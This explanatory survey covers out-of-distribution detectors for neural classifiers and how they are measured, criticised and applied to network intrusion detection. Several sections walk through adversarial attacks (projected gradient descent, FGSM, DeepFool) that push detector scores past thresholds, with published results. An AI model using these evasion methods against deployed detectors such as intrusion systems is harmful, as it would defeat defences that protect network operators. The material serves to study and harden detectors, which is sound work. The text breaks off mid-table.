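# Out-of-distribution detection under attack and drift: how reliable it is, and what traffic models show

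## What an out-of-distribution detector computes and how it is judged

A neural network classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even when the input belongs to none of them. A network built to tell cats from dogs will label a photograph of an aeroplane as a cat or a dog. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to catch such inputs before anyone relies on the label. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not.

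An OOD detector has two parts. A function s turns an input x into one number, and a threshold τ turns that number into a decision:

accept x as ID if s(x) ≥ τ; reject x as OOD if s(x) < τ

By convention, a higher score means a more familiar input. Much of the research concerns post-hoc detectors, which compute the score from a trained classifier without changing it. The threshold τ usually comes from ID data alone. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) describes the common practice of choosing τ so that the detector accepts a high fraction of ID inputs, typically 95%.

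### Covariate shift and semantic shift

*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines two ways inputs can depart from the training data, using the joint distribution P(x, y) of inputs and labels. Under covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays fixed. The classes are the same but look different, as when a classifier trained on photographs of ostriches is given drawings of ostriches. Under semantic shift, the new inputs belong to classes absent from the training data.

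The distinction matters because the two kinds of input call for different responses. A classifier may still label a drawing of an ostrich correctly, so rejecting the drawing could discard a correct answer. But it has no correct label to give an input from a new class. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) makes a similar point about systems that keep learning, whose operators might want to denoise one unfamiliar input, discard another and retrain on a third.

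Researchers test detectors on two tasks. New-class detection counts an input as OOD if its class is missing from the training data. Failure detection counts an input as OOD if the classifier gets it wrong. To separate the effects of new classes and covariate shift, Yang and colleagues assembled 31,807 images from 637 classes that are absent from ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The images came from the same collection process as ImageNet-1K. They ran nine detectors on 13 network architectures and found that the newer detectors reacted more strongly to covariate shift than to new classes. In one example, zooming in on a picture of an ostrich left the classifier's prediction unchanged but lowered the picture's ranking by 38% and 40% under two recent detectors.

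Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly to change a model's output. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) classifies them as covariate shift, which fits the definition because the alteration changes the input but not its true class.

### Five scores

The simplest scores use only the logits, the raw numbers f_1(x), …, f_K(x) that the last layer of a classifier produces, one for each of K classes. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

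p_c(x) = exp(f_c(x)) / [exp(f_1(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x))]

**Maximum softmax probability (MSP)** is the largest of the softmax probabilities, s(x) = max_c p_c(x). Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and it remains one. For the logits (5, 1, 0), the exponentials are 148.41, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 152.13, so the score is 148.41 / 152.13, or about 0.976.

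**Energy** keeps the denominator that MSP divides by. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define

E(x) = −T · log[exp(f_1(x)/T) + … + exp(f_K(x)/T)]

where T is a temperature, normally 1, and they use −E(x) as the score. For the same logits it is log 152.13, about 5.02. The two scores are closely related, since log MSP equals E(x) plus the largest logit (here −5.02 + 5 = −0.02). MSP therefore ignores the overall height of the logits. The logits (10, 6, 5) have the same MSP of 0.976, but their negative energy is 10.02. Liu and colleagues give a real case, using a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number from another data set, SVHN, got softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, while their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

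**ODIN**, which Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced, changes both the softmax and the input. It divides the logits by a large temperature T, and writes S(x; T) for the resulting maximum probability. It then nudges the input a small distance ε in the direction that raises that probability,

x̃ = x − ε · sign(−∇ log S(x; T))

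where ∇ is the gradient with respect to x, and takes S(x̃; T) as the score. The nudge tends to raise the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images, which widens the gap. In one of their set-ups T was 1,000 and ε was 0.0012. At that temperature the logits (5, 1, 0) give about 0.3343 before any nudge, barely above one third. For large T the score is approximately (1/K) · [1 + (largest logit − mean logit)/T], so what survives is how far the top logit stands above the average.

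Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN's T and ε on 1,000 images from each OOD data set, although they report that the choice of tuning images seems to matter little. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) object in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* that such samples are often unavailable in advance.

Their own score, the **Mahalanobis distance**, reads features instead of logits: the vector φ(x) of activations in the layer before the last. From the training data they compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c and a single covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The score is

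s(x) = max_c −(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

or minus the squared distance to the nearest class mean, in units of the spread of the training features. A deviation along a direction in which training features vary widely counts for less than the same deviation along a direction in which they hardly vary. The complete method also nudges the input, as ODIN does, and combines scores from several layers. These additions matter a good deal. With a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the plain score rejected 54.5% of house numbers and the complete method 96.4%.

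The Mahalanobis score assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on trained features and found that they do not, so their **nearest-neighbour distance** makes no such assumption. They scale each feature vector to length one, z = φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖, and find the k-th closest training vector, z_(k). The score is s(x) = −‖z − z_(k)‖, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10.

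### AUROC and FPR95

Published comparisons mostly report two metrics. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

Suppose that four ID inputs score 9, 8, 7 and 3, and four OOD inputs score 5, 4, 2 and 1. The ID inputs that scored 9, 8 and 7 each beat all four OOD inputs, and the one that scored 3 beats two of them. The ID input therefore scores higher in 14 of the 16 ID-OOD pairs, and the AUROC is 14/16 = 0.875. To accept at least 95% of four ID inputs, the detector has to accept all four, so the threshold is 3. It then also accepts the OOD inputs that scored 5 and 4, and FPR95 is 50%. The lowest-scoring ID input loses only two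 of the 16 pairs, but it alone determines the threshold. If 6% of ID inputs score below every OOD input and the other 94% score above every OOD input, the AUROC is 0.94 and FPR95 is 100%.

Real results show a milder form of the same pattern. In one comparison by Liang and colleagues, MSP on a CIFAR-10 classifier had an AUROC of 0.941 against shrunken ImageNet pictures but still accepted 40.8% of them. The two measures can also rank detectors differently. On pictures of textures, Liu and colleagues found that energy had a better FPR95 than MSP (52.8% versus 59.3%) but a worse AUROC (0.852 versus 0.885).

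Sun and colleagues compared all five scores on CIFAR-10 classifiers with standard training, averaging over five sets of unrelated images:

| Score | Reads | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | logits | 0.9086 | 57.67% |
| ODIN | logits, after a nudge to the input | 0.9304 | 38.43% |
| Energy | logits | 0.9305 | 38.02% |
| Mahalanobis | features | 0.8650 | 37.94% |
| Nearest neighbour | features | 0.9455 | 29.15% |

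The averages obscure large differences between test sets. The Mahalanobis score accepted 9.2% of house numbers but 83.5% of the scenes in another set, Places365. A detector's rank depends heavily on which unfamiliar images the tester chooses.

Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are, and Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other. If a system receives a million ID inputs and 100 OOD inputs a day, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs rejects 50,000 of them. Even if the detector catches all 100 OOD inputs, only about one in 500 rejected inputs is OOD.

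### The objection that the scores measure something else

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better logit-based and feature-based scores cannot solve out-of-distribution detection. Logit-based scores measure the classifier's uncertainty about which known label to assign. Feature-based scores measure how far an input's features lie from the training features. Neither quantity is the probability that the input came from a different distribution, and training does not require a classifier to learn the features that would reveal this. If a dog happens to share the features that a classifier uses to tell trucks from cars, the classifier will confidently label the dog a truck.

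A network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) classified them with 95% accuracy. When it was shown dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

One study measured how much of the error is unavoidable for large networks. It trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images, which no real detector could do, and used its performance as a ceiling for feature-based scores. Even with the largest model in the study, a vision transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data, the classifier fell more than 5 percentage points short of perfect on the ImageNet-OOD images. Existing scores were well below this ceiling, largely because they give weight to features that are irrelevant to distinguishing ID from OOD images. Keeping only the most useful feature directions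 raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But picking those directions required the OOD data, and the directions that helped with one OOD data set hurt with others.

Logit-based scores can mistake ID inputs for OOD and OOD inputs for ID. ImageNet photographs that contain several objects are ID, but the classifier labels them with low confidence, and the scores separated them from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Many OOD images get confident labels. Across 14 models and three OOD data sets, MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%. Text was even harder. A language model that classified whether one sentence follows from another accepted as ID at least 95% of inputs from a data set of image captions.

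Modelling the density of the training data, p(x), also has a flaw. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is OOD depends on the ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x), which p(x) alone does not determine. Li and colleagues illustrate this with ID data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The exact model of the ID data gives the same score to points equally far from 0 on either side, although only those far to the right are likely to be OOD. Its AUROC works out to about 0.86, compared with about 0.92 for a score that ranks points from left to right, even though that score is a terrible model of the ID data.

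Another remedy is outlier exposure: training the classifier to be uncertain on an auxiliary set of outliers. The training loss becomes

L = (average cross-entropy on ID data with true labels) + α · (average cross-entropy on outliers with uniform labels)

where cross-entropy is the usual penalty for assigning low probability to the target label, and a uniform label spreads the probability equally over all K classes. Li and colleagues trained two versions of ResNet-18, a small image network, on CIFAR-10. One had standard training, and the other had α = 0.5 and outliers from a set of small ImageNet pictures called TIN-597. They repeated each run with three random seeds. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of six OOD data sets, though not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. It also made the classifier worse at its main job. Its accuracy on ID images fell, and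 on known classes under covariate shift, such as blurred or noisy CIFAR-10 pictures, it fell by more than 10%.

It is unclear how general that loss of accuracy is, because the experiment used one architecture and one set of outliers. Liu and colleagues had obtained much better results by fine-tuning an already trained network for ten epochs with a far larger pool of outliers. Standard outlier exposure cut average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 51.0% to 8.5%, and their own energy-based variant reached 3.3% with similar ID accuracy. However, they did not focus on accuracy under covariate shift, where Li and colleagues found the largest loss. A classifier trained to give low confidence on any unusual input will also give low confidence on unusual examples of known classes.

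### The case for using them anyway

The ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x) depends on the distribution of OOD inputs, which nobody knows before those inputs arrive. A detector built without OOD examples therefore has to rely on a proxy. Supplying examples doesn't remove the problem, because the detector can still fail on other kinds of OOD input. When Li and colleagues added an explicit "other" class and filled it with cups and skyscrapers, the network recognised bottles and cans as OOD but failed on hamsters and mice, which were closer to porcupines, one of its known classes. Detection therefore can't be guaranteed, but a proxy may still be good enough for a given kind of input, which has to be tested empirically.

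Detectors fitted on ID data alone sometimes work well. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found the same gap as Li and colleagues. A reader with access to OOD labels recovered the signal with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector fitted on ID data alone matched it. Yet on scanned documents, with whole classes such as memos or résumés removed from training, the plain Mahalanobis score achieved AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. The study's first detector had scored 0.326, far worse than chance, because the supposedly unfamiliar class was in the training data. Removing that class and retraining raised the score to 0.911. For one newsgroup topic in the same study, however, every ID-only detector scored between 0.51 and 0.60.

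Li and colleagues concede that MSP is still highly competitive, and they find that pre-training on large and varied data usually helps. On the ImageNet-OOD images, using the largest logit as the score gave an FPR95 of 84.6% for ResNet-18 and 44.8% for their largest pre-trained transformer. Part of the improvement in such comparisons may come from pre-training data that already contain the "unfamiliar" classes, as they note for some of their best models.

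The objection is much weaker for failure detection, because uncertainty about the label is close to what failure detection aims to measure. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that MSP separated a CIFAR-10 classifier's correct answers from its errors with an AUROC of 0.93. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes that other post-hoc OOD scores can also be used for this. According to Yang and colleagues, no modern detector beats MSP at failure detection.

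A proxy can also come with a limited guarantee. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) explains that ranking a score against held-out ID data turns it into a hypothesis test. If m of the n held-out inputs score no higher than x, the p-value for x is (m + 1)/(n + 1). Rejecting x whenever this is at most 0.05 wrongly rejects no more than 5% of ID inputs on average, however poor the score is. The guarantee requires new ID inputs to be statistically interchangeable with the held-out ones, and it does not limit how many OOD inputs are accepted.

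### From images to network traffic

Such a detector might be useful in network intrusion detection. An intrusion detection system is software that labels network traffic as benign or as an attack. Corsini and Yang (2023), in *Are Existing Out-Of-Distribution Techniques Suitable for Network Intrusion Detection?*, explain that inspecting the contents of individual packets has become less common because of encryption and the volume of traffic. Many systems instead work on flows. A flow is the set of packets that make up one communication, summarised as a vector of sizes, counts and timings. Packets in the same flow share a source address, destination address, source port, destination port and protocol, which together are called a five-tuple.

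CIC-IDS2017, a widely used test set from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, contains labelled flows from five days of staged traffic in July 2017. The first day is entirely benign, and the other four include attacks such as password guessing, denial of service and port scans. Faults in the data make any accuracy figure based on it harder to interpret.

Flows differ from images in ways that could cause a detector to fail. Pixel values are bounded, whereas a flow mixes discrete features with continuous ones that have no upper limit. Corsini and Yang also point out that a new attack may not look unusual the way a picture of a new object does. They expect most change in traffic to be covariate shift, since an attack remains an attack even when the attacker disguises it. They distinguish traffic that resembles the training data from three harder cases: known traffic that gradually shifts,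 new traffic that falls in an unusual region, and a new attack built so that the classifier mislabels it. An ideal detector would raise an alert in all three, but they consider the last extremely difficult to catch using only the classifier and its training data.

The standard test leaves out two features of this setting, the first of which is an adversary who chooses the input. AUROC and FPR95 average over OOD inputs that the tester picked without regard to the detector, while an attacker needs only one input that scores above the threshold. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) note that the standard benchmark suite, OpenOOD, omits adversarial inputs, and they distinguish attacks on the classifier alone from attacks also meant to fool the detector.

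AUROC and FPR95 also do not depend on the order of the test inputs, because the detector scores each input on its own. Network traffic arrives as a stream that can undergo concept drift, a change over time in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. Under drift, each flow may look ordinary while the stream as a whole moves away from the training data.

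## How an attacker gets past the detector

An attacker can usually get past a detector by making a small change to an existing input. Researchers call this change, δ, an adversarial perturbation, and they bound its size. For images, the usual bound is a budget ε on each coordinate, meaning one colour value of one pixel. Colour values run from 0 to 255 and researchers rescale them to between 0 and 1, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight levels. The bound is meant to keep the picture's content the same. A picture of a horse still shows a horse after a few levels of noise, so if the original was ID, the altered copy is too.

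### Three goals

The attacker may want an OOD input to look familiar. With s for the detector's score and τ for its threshold, as before, the problem is to

maximise s(x + δ) over δ, subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε for every coordinate i

and the attack succeeds if s(x + δ) ≥ τ. This is an OOD→ID attack. An ID→OOD attack runs the other way and makes an ID input look foreign:

minimise s(x + δ) over δ, subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε for every i

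It succeeds if s(x + δ) < τ. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, define both attacks in an equivalent form.

Or the attacker may want the classifier to give an ID input the wrong label without the detector rejecting it. If y is the true label and L is the classifier's cross-entropy loss, the problem is to

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to s(x + δ) ≥ τ and |δ_i| ≤ ε for every i

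The extra constraint makes this harder than an ordinary attack on a classifier. One way to handle it is to replace the constraint with a penalty and maximise L + λ · min(s(x + δ) − τ, 0). The second term is zero while the detector accepts the input and negative once the score s drops below the threshold τ, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a car that reads road signs to show how the consequences of these attacks differ. After an OOD→ID attack, the detector accepts a mailbox, the classifier labels it a stop sign and the car takes the wrong action. After an ID→OOD attack, the detector rejects a real stop sign and the car fails to act on it. If an attack makes the classifier read the stop sign as a speed limit and the detector accepts the sign, the car acts on the misreading without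 any warning. Earlier work had concentrated on OOD→ID attacks, and Chen and colleagues believed they were the first to consider ID→OOD attacks.

### Projected gradient descent on a detector score

Nobody can solve these problems exactly for a large network, because that would mean checking every perturbation within the budget. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD). An OOD→ID attack with PGD goes as follows:

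1. Pick a random starting perturbation δ within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient ∇s(x + δ), which gives the effect on the score of a small change in each coordinate.
3. Move every coordinate by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the score: δ ← δ + α · sign(∇s(x + δ)).
4. Project δ back into the allowed set. If a coordinate of δ has left the range from −ε to ε, move it to the nearer end, and do the same for any colour value that has left the range from 0 to 1.
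5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

For an ID→OOD attack, step 3 subtracts instead of adding. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the version with a single step of size ε.

With ε = 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255, a coordinate of δ that starts at 3/255 and always has a positive gradient moves to 5/255, then 7/255, then 9/255, which the projection cuts back to 8/255. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. The ten steps add up to 20/255, so even a coordinate that starts at −8/255 can reach 8/255. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) used these settings against most of the detectors they tested in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*

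Instead of optimizing the detector's score directly, an attacker can optimize any quantity that changes with it. To attack MSP, Chen and colleagues pushed the softmax output for ID images towards equal probabilities for all classes. For OOD images, they lowered the output's entropy so that one class dominated. The complete Mahalanobis detector combines distances from several layers in a logistic regression, so they attacked the regression's output probability. They calculated this attack without including the small change that the detector itself makes to the input.

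All of this assumes a white-box attacker, one who knows the network's weights and can compute gradients. That assumption favors the attacker, but it is more realistic when a post-hoc detector is added to a network that anyone can download. Building a detector without usable gradients doesn't help much because, as Lorenz and colleagues note, an attacker can compute gradients from a differentiable approximation instead.

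PGD can miss the best perturbation, so the error it causes is a lower bound on the error that the best attack within the budget would cause. A successful attack proves that a detector is vulnerable, but a detector that withstands one attack may still fail against a stronger one.

### Why invisible changes move the score so far

The arithmetic is easiest for a linear score, s(x) = w · x, where w is a vector of weights. A perturbation changes the score by

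s(x + δ) − s(x) = w_1·δ_1 + w_2·δ_2 + … + w_d·δ_d

Each term is largest when δ_i equals ε and has the same sign as w_i. The greatest possible change is therefore

ε · (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_d|)

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 coordinates. If the average |w_i| is 0.01 and ε is 8/255, each coordinate moves the score by only about 0.0003 on average. These changes all have the same sign, so they add up to (8/255) × 3,072 × 0.01, or about 0.96.

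Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because most of its contributions cancel. If every weight has size 0.01 and each coordinate moves by 8/255 in a random direction, the typical change in the score is (8/255) × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The attack changes the score about 55 times as much. A detector can therefore perform well in tests with noisy images and still fail against a perturbation that looks like noise to a person.

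The same arithmetic applies when an attacker alters both groups of inputs. Suppose ID images score 1 point higher than OOD images on average. Raising the OOD scores by 0.96 nearly closes the gap. If the attacker also lowers the ID scores by 0.96, the OOD images score 0.92 higher on average, and the detector ranks most ID-OOD pairs in the wrong order.

A deep network is not linear, so its gradient changes from point to point, and PGD therefore recomputes it at every step. For a linear score, one FGSM step would give the optimum. The number of coordinates still seems to matter in real networks. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) enlarged CIFAR images to 384 × 384 pixels to suit a vision transformer, which gave the attack 144 times as many coordinates. Detectors that worked at lower resolutions were harder to fool.

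### Attacks on the detector itself

Three studies between 2020 and 2022 ran gradient attacks directly on detector scores. The table gives the AUROC before and after the attack for two scores that all three tested.

| Study | ID and OOD images | ε | Images attacked | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | CIFAR-10; six other sets | 1/255 | both | 0.916 → 0.103 | 0.885 → 0.325 |
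| Fort | CIFAR-100; CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | OOD | 0.943 → 0.275 | 0.980 → 0.413 |
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues | CIFAR-10; eight other sets | 8/255 | ID | 0.975 → 0.448 | 0.995 → 0.136 |
| | | 8/255 | OOD | 0.975 → 0.172 | 0.995 → 0.495 |
| | | 8/255 | both | 0.975 → 0.002 | 0.995 → 0.000 |

Chen and colleagues attacked a DenseNet, a convolutional network with 100 layers, using ten steps of PGD and a budget of 1/255. This is the smallest budget that makes sense for stored images, since it allows each colour value to change by one level. Outlier exposure, the best approach on unaltered images, gave no protection, and its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 rose from 4.5% to 99.99%. Lyons Keenan and colleagues got a similar result with a larger budget of 8/255 on a small image network trained with outlier exposure. Its AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 images from pictures of house numbers fell from 0.997 to 0.042 when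 they attacked the CIFAR-10 images, and to 0.0000 when they attacked the house numbers.

The damage also depends on the task. On German traffic signs, which are much easier to tell apart from the OOD images, the same one-level attack by Chen and colleagues only lowered the AUROC of MSP from 0.985 to 0.733, but it raised FPR95 from 1.1% to 97.6%. The 97.6% figure assumes a threshold low enough to accept 95% of the *attacked* ID images. An operator who had fixed the threshold beforehand on clean images would let through fewer OOD images but wrongly reject more real traffic signs.

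Fort chose a harder task, in which familiar and unfamiliar pictures look alike and differ only in what they show. A large pre-trained vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score had reached an AUROC of 0.980 on it, above a human benchmark of about 0.96. One attack changed a picture of a crab from a typical ID image into one classed confidently as OOD, raising its distance score from about 1,000 to about 2,800. Another lowered the score of an aeroplane picture from about 2,800 to about 600. The AUROCs in the table come from 128 attacked CIFAR-10 pictures.

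CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, did worst in Fort's tests. Its detector compares an image with the names of the known classes and the names of the unfamiliar ones, and its AUROC fell from 0.947 to below 0.10. The *relative* Mahalanobis distance did best, with its AUROC falling from 0.971 to 0.718. It takes the distance to each class and subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data. Averaging the scores of several detectors also helped. These differences hold at a budget of one level but not at larger budgets. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked both groups of images at 8/255, the relative Mahalanobis distance on their vision transformer had an AUROC of 0.025.

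The table also shows that, in the tests by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, attacking ID images hurt the Mahalanobis score more, while attacking OOD images hurt MSP more. A plausible explanation is that a squared distance has no upper limit, so it is easier to push an ID image's features away from every class mean than to steer an OOD image's features close to one. Raising an OOD image's MSP takes only one dominant logit, whereas lowering an ID image's MSP requires several logits to be nearly equal.

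Azizmalayeri and colleagues focused mainly on detectors trained to resist attacks. They argue that earlier tests made these detectors look better than they were, either by using very small perturbation budgets or by attacking the wrong part of the system. One defence, OSAD, had been tested only against attacks on its classifier. Its detection AUROC was 0.813 when they repeated that kind of attack, but 0.544 when they attacked the detector instead. The attack on the detector was also a weak test of the classifier, leaving its accuracy at 77.7%, whereas the attack on the classifier cut it to 41.9%.

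### Attacks on the classifier alone

Chen and colleagues think a detector should not reject an image just because someone has altered it to fool the classifier. A slightly altered CIFAR-10 picture still shows one of the ten classes, so they still count it as ID. They attacked the classifier at 1/255, set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of clean images, and counted how many attacked images it rejected. On CIFAR-10, MSP rejected 10.8% and the Mahalanobis score 7.1%, not much more than the 5% of clean images that each rejects. On CIFAR-100, MSP rejected only 0.06%, which means it scored the attacked images as more ID than clean ones.

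Lorenz and colleagues accept that the attacked images are altered versions of ID data, but they still want detectors to catch them. They add to the definition the condition that the parts of the image that most influence the classifier must differ between the original and the attacked copy. They measured this with Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of those parts, and found that attacks often shift them. The disagreement is about the detector's task. Accepting an altered image of a horse is correct in new-class detection but a mistake in failure detection, which is the more useful reading for anyone who relies on the label.

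Lorenz and colleagues tested 16 post-hoc detectors, among them all five scores described earlier. They attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 and on a 200-class part of ImageNet, and two networks trained on the full ImageNet-1K: a ResNet-50 and Swin-T, a small vision transformer. The budget was 8/255 on the CIFAR sets and 4/255 on ImageNet. Each detector then had to separate the clean test images from the attacked ones. They used four attacks:

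- FGSM, the single-step attack.
- PGD, applied to the classifier's loss.
- DeepFool, which treats the boundary between two classes as if it were flat and looks for the smallest change that crosses it.
- Masked PGD, which alters only a randomly placed patch (8 × 8 pixels on CIFAR, 60 × 60 on ImageNet) but has no limit on the size of the change, so the patch is visible.

The published results give identical figures for the 200-class ImageNet set and for Swin-T. Two different networks on two different data sets could hardly produce this, so at least one of the columns must be wrong, and neither is safe to use. The remaining results are for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K. For the ResNet-50, six of the detectors had these AUROCs:

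| Score | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Masked PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.705 | 0.041 | 0.608 | 0.222 |
| Energy | 0.744 | 0.001 | 0.638 | 0.106 |
| ODIN | 0.726 | 0.009 | 0.655 | 0.159 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.684 | 0.557 | 0.581 | 0.484 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.529 | 0.9995 | 0.492 | 0.900 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.733 | 0.952 | 0.651 | 0.510 |
| *Attacks that fooled the classifier* | *93.3%* | *99.97%* | *100%* | *98.5%* |

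Under PGD, 12 of the 16 detectors had an AUROC of 0.052 or less. The effect was weaker on smaller images, but 11 of the 16 still scored below 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and 14 did on CIFAR-100.

### What an AUROC near zero means

An AUROC of 0.001 is far worse than chance. In 999 out of 1,000 random pairs of one clean and one attacked image, the detector scores the attacked image as more familiar. The ranking is almost completely reversed, so changing the sign of the energy score would raise the AUROC to 0.999.

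The likely cause is that PGD keeps raising the loss on the true class after the label is already wrong, until it runs out of steps. This usually moves the image far into another class's region. The winning logit ends up larger than it would be for a natural photograph, so the logit-based scores rate the image as more familiar. DeepFool stops just past the boundary, where the wrong label has only a narrow lead. Most of the detectors therefore rate its images as slightly less familiar than clean ones, with AUROCs around 0.6.

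Because of the inversion, a detector that also rejected images that look too familiar would catch the PGD images in the experiment, but not the DeepFool images. An attacker who knew about the upper limit could also stop PGD earlier, when the score was in the normal range. Flipping the sign of the score would be worse, since the detector would then accept the ordinary OOD images it was built to reject.

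### The Mahalanobis result and adaptive attacks

The most striking figure in the study is the Mahalanobis score's 0.9995 under PGD. At a threshold that accepted 95% of clean images, the detector let through only 0.05% of the attacked ones. Lorenz and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to the score's use of the feature covariance. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same detector, with the same covariance matrix, was at chance against DeepFool and barely above it against FGSM. It seems more likely that the score reacts to how far PGD overshoots the class boundary. Features pushed deep into the wrong class's region may be far from that class's mean, which a distance detects and a logit does not. A perturbation that barely crosses the boundary leaves the features close to those of natural images.

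The attacks in the experiment were designed to fool the classifier, and the detector only scored the results. The 0.9995 is therefore no evidence of safety against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the detector it has to pass. All three earlier studies had already run adaptive attacks on Mahalanobis scores. In every test in the table of those studies, the AUROC fell below 0.5, and in the most severe one, at 8/255 on both groups of images, it fell to 0.000. The AUROC stayed higher on the German traffic signs, where Chen and colleagues' one-level attack lowered it from 0.983 to 0.705.

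Those studies used other networks and smaller images, and they ran OOD→ID and ID→OOD attacks, so their results don't show how often an attacker could fool the ResNet-50 and its Mahalanobis detector together. Fooling both might be harder than fooling either one, because a joint attack has to do both within a single budget. The results for OSAD also suggest this, since an attack on one part left the other working fairly well.

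DeepFool's results suggest that getting past the detector as well may not be much harder than fooling the classifier alone. It fooled the ResNet-50 on every image, and the Mahalanobis detector accepted 93.2% of the altered images, even though DeepFool makes no use of the detector. MSP, the oldest score in the study, did better but still accepted 72.7%. These results aren't strictly comparable with those for PGD at 4/255, because DeepFool minimises the size of its change instead of keeping to a fixed budget.

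Lorenz and colleagues acknowledge that they left out adaptive attacks. They propose four levels of testing for a detector. The first is a strong attack with standard settings, and they advise against FGSM because a single step is too weak. The second adds larger networks and more realistic data, the third a worked-out strategy for countering the attack, and the fourth adaptive attacks. They include the fourth level for completeness and do not consider it the ultimate goal for OOD detectors. They consider a detector less than a full defence, and they think every defence eventually fails to some attack. They also observe that current detectors can handle either natural or adversarial shifts, but rarely both. They ask other researchers to run at least the first level, even for detectors that were never meant to resist attack.

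Testing first against an attacker who ignores the detector is sensible when the detector's job is to spot unfamiliar photographs, because if it fails, there is little point in building a cleverer attack. When attackers are the reason for having the detector, as in network intrusion detection, it also needs testing against attackers who try to evade it, because passing the first test doesn't show that it is safe. On that test alone, the Mahalanobis score would have looked like a solution under PGD, but published attacks had already broken it at a quarter of the budget.

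## Training and certifying detectors against attack

The most direct defence against PGD is to run it during training. At each step, the trainer attacks the current network, then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the right output on the attacked inputs. Researchers used this method, called adversarial training, to protect classifiers before they applied it to OOD detectors. It stops the attacks that the trainer can find, whereas certified detection aims for a bound that no attack within the budget can break. Smoothing tries to cancel the perturbation when the input arrives.

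### Adversarial training with outliers

Chen and colleagues proposed a defence, ALOE, alongside their attacks. It needs labelled ID images and a large pool of unlabelled outliers, for which they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after removing the CIFAR pictures from it. Training chooses the network's weights to minimise

(average over ID images of max_δ [−log p_y(x + δ)]) + λ · (average over outliers of max_δ [cross-entropy between p(x + δ) and the uniform label])

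where p is the softmax output, y is the true class, λ is 0.5 and every coordinate of δ stays between −ε and ε. This is outlier exposure with an attacker inside each term. On an ID image, the attacker looks for the perturbation that makes the network least sure of the true class. On an outlier, the attacker looks for the one that moves the output furthest from uniform. PGD approximates both maxima, and at a budget of 1/255 it takes only two steps, so training offers no guarantee about perturbations that PGD misses.

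The gains at that budget were large. With an attack on both groups of images, the best undefended detector (outlier exposure combined with ODIN) had an AUROC of 0.343 on CIFAR-10, and ALOE with ODIN had 0.927, a gain of 58.4 percentage points. On CIFAR-100 the AUROC rose from 0.200 to 0.666, a gain of 46.59 points. Chen and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the objective missing. On CIFAR-10, with MSP as the score, they obtained:

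| Training | Clean AUROC | Attacked AUROC, 1/255 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.916 | 0.103 | 94.08% |
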